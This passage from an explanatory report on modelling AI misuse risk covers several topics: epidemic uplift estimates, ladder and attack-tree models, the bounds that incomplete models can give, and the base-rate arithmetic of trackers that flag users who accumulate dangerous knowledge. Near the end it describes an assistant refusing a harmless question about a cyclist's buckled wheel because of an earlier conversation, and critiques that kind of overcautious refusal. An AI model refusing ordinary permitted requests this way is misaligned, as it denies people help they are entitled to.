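| | Without the uplift | With the uplift |
|---|---|---|
| People with the ability | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.9 million) |
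| Chance of an epidemic each year | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Expected deaths each year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

The number of able people rises elevenfold but the risk only about sevenfold, because most of the additional people belong to groups that Righetti considers less likely than specialists to try. The overlap between the ranges does not mean that AI might make no difference, because both columns depend on many of the same uncertain quantities, such as the number of deaths, and an error in one of these would move both columns in the same direction. The ratio between the columns is therefore more reliable than either figure alone, but a risk threshold usually requires the absolute figure.

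Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths at about $100 billion and concludes that they would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the estimates and gave their own. Their median figures were 2,000 deaths without the uplift and 8,000 with it. At the same value per death, the increase is about $50 billion, half the threshold. People who accept the same model can therefore disagree about whether AI has reached the threshold.

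The result also depends on which of a trial's task results the analyst uses. In the Active Site trial, the AI group was 14 points ahead on one core task but slightly behind on all three together. An analyst who entered the single-task result into a model like this would estimate a large increase in risk, but would estimate no increase using the result for all three.

GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* also presents a model of this kind, for destructive software that spreads by itself.

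### What an actor still lacks

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Carter Musheno's 2026 article for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, takes a less numerical approach. It describes a ladder leading to a gate, the point at which a harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor. The gate's height represents how hard that point is to reach, not how severe the harm would be. The rungs are things like expertise, money, materials and access. An actor already has some of them, AI adds others, and the rest are missing. The same model may bring a well-equipped organisation to the gate while leaving a novice far below it.

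Musheno argues that AI can supply most of the steps in a cyberattack, because the whole operation takes place on computers. In other fields, AI leaves large gaps. It can write propaganda but does not provide an audience that trusts the writer, and it can advise on laboratory work but does not provide the materials. In one study, people with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol. Musheno points out that this study measured writing, and contrasts it with the Active Site trial.

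The article recommends that evaluators specify the harmful outcome, the actor and what that actor already has. They should then identify which barrier the model weakens, how much faster, larger or more reliable this makes the attempt, and which physical and human constraints remain. Safeguards can then protect the weakened barrier. Specifying what the actor already has would also supply the baseline missing from several of the companies' thresholds.

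The ladder is simpler than an attack tree because it has only one way up. It is in effect a single AND node, and counting its missing rungs has the same faults as counting filled boxes on a tree.

### Lower bounds and upper bounds

Jackson and colleagues held their workshop to discuss how far such models could support decisions. The 22 participants worked on AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. One of their main concerns was that a model covers only the scenarios its builders included, so many current methods may give lower bounds on the total risk. This is a problem for thresholds and assurances of safety, which need upper bounds.

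Suppose a museum will not store paintings in a cellar if the yearly chance of a flood is above 10%. An analyst estimates the chance of a flood from burst pipes or blocked drains at 14%. If that figure is right, the cellar is over the limit, because other causes can only add to the total. But if the estimate is 6%, the cellar could still be over the limit, because groundwater might add another 5%. An incomplete model can therefore show that a risk is above a threshold, provided the figures it includes aren't too high, but it can't show that the risk is below one.

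The figures are also hard to check. An insurer can compare a flood model with records of past floods, but nobody can do this for catastrophes that have not happened, and waiting for them would defeat the purpose of the model. Participants suggested testing parts of a model instead, for example by comparing its estimate of uplift with the result of a randomised trial. They also suggested checking how much the answer changes when the inputs change and whether the same variables remain the most important, although a model can pass both of these checks and still be wrong.

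The participants largely agreed that the choice of model depends on the question. Deciding whether an AI system has crossed a threshold requires a model that is clear near that threshold. Choosing between safeguards requires one that represents how each safeguard prevents harm. Using several models with different assumptions may also be better than using one, because differences in their results show which assumptions matter. Two models might give very different estimates of yearly damage and still rank three safeguards in the same order. The matching rankings are less reassuring if both models rely on the same experts.

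Some participants thought developers should build the basic models and independent evaluators should challenge them. Participants also warned against letting one organisation both provide services to a developer and audit it. This matters because a developer may have to delay a product if its own model shows that a threshold has been crossed.

The best argument for using these models despite their faults is that companies have to decide whether to release AI systems anyway. A company that releases one has judged the risk acceptable, whether or not it wrote down a number. Writing down the steps lets critics find the assumption they reject, and Righetti provides an online calculator where readers can enter their own assumptions. The steps can also be useful when the total is unreliable. The Reactor Safety Study's probabilities were very uncertain, but the study drew attention to small leaks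 and operators' mistakes, both of which were involved in the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

Jackson and colleagues say the aim is to give people enough information for a reasonable decision, not to predict the future perfectly. This is a convincing defence of using a model to compare safeguards or decide what to test next, but a weaker one of claiming that the risk is acceptably low.

### One dangerous user in a million

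None of the company thresholds in the table concerns what a particular user has learned. A tracker like Isak and Dressman's could provide an individual threshold by flagging an account once it has received enough of the components on a list. What a flag means depends on how rare dangerous users are. Suppose, with made-up rates, that one user in a million is dangerous, and that a tracker flags 75% of dangerous users and 0.1% of innocent ones. Among a million users, it flags about 1,000 innocent people for an expected 0.75 dangerous ones. The probability that a flagged person is dangerous is

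$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.000001}{0.75 \times 0.000001 + 0.001 \times 0.999999} \approx 0.00075$$

or about one in 1,300. The flag is strong evidence, since it makes the person 750 times more likely to be dangerous than before. But dangerous users are so rare that nearly everyone it picks out is innocent.

| Dangerous users per million | False alarm rate | Innocent people flagged | Dangerous people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is dangerous |
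|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.75 | 1 in 1,300 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1 in 130 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 75 | 1 in 14 |
| 1 | 0.001% | 10 | 0.75 | 1 in 14 |

Nobody knows the true rate, and it depends on the type of misuse. For the epidemic scenario, Righetti estimates that about 0.06 in every million science graduates would try each year with AI's help. At that rate, the same tracker would flag about 22,000 innocent people for each dangerous one. Less extreme kinds of misuse are probably much more common.

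A tracker of accumulated knowledge will tend to raise false alarms about the people who ask the most about a subject, such as students and professionals. If one user in a thousand works in the field and the tracker flags all of them, they alone account for the 0.1% false alarm rate.

Repeated checks make this worse. If the software checked every account once a month, and each check had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, it would wrongly flag about 12,000 of the million users within a year. In practice the number would be lower, because the same people would set it off repeatedly. But if the tracker never removes a mark, as with Ray and Poolsapassit's ratio, a flagged person would stay flagged.

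### What a flag could justify

Airport staff search a great many bags for each weapon they find. Most passengers accept this, but they would not accept being arrested on the same evidence. Similarly, a flag that is wrong more than 99.9% of the time might justify a response that places very little burden on an innocent person.

Humans could review the flagged accounts, but even reviewers who never made a mistake would have to examine about 1,300 accounts for each dangerous user they found. At half an hour per account, that is about four months of full-time work. Whether review helps depends on what information the reviewer has that the tracker lacked. If the reviewer also catches 75% of dangerous users, wrongly confirms 0.1% of innocent ones, and makes errors independent of the tracker's, the chance that a confirmed person is dangerous rises to 36%. But a reviewer who reads the same conversations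 may be misled by the same things. If the reviewer instead wrongly confirms 10% of the innocent people flagged, that chance is only about one in 180.

Refusing to answer a question disrupts the user less than closing their account and doesn't require judging the person, so a developer can refuse the most dangerous requests from everybody. Anthropic uses automated classifiers to guard against chemical and biological misuse, with exemptions for trusted users. Exemptions help the professionals a tracker would flag most often, though they may have to prove who they are.

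A refusal based on an accumulated record is harder to defend, because the latest question may be harmless by itself. For example, an assistant might refuse to discuss a cyclist's buckled wheel in March because the cyclist asked about brakes in January. The refusal also prevents almost no uplift if the answer is in any library. Such a refusal is easiest to justify when the answer would supply the one thing a person still lacks and cannot easily get elsewhere, but a record of conversations rarely shows what else the person has.

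Closing an account or contacting the police would require evidence of intent, and a person's knowledge is poor evidence of that. If a catastrophe is possible, even a one in 1,300 chance is a good argument for precautions that impose little burden. For a more serious response, the calculation must also include the chance that the person could complete the task and the chance that the response would stop them.

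Tracking cumulative uplift reduces the privacy of all million users, including those the tracker never flags. Software that judges each message separately can discard it afterwards, but the tracker has to link conversations that may be months apart. During review, a stranger reads the conversations of about 1,000 innocent people, perhaps including questions about their health or family. The tracker's record is itself sensitive because it ranks people by how close they seem to be to a dangerous ability, and people who don't know about it can't correct its mistakes. A company could reduce the intrusion by keeping only the marks on the tree and deleting the conversations, but a reviewer then couldn't check whether the marks were right.
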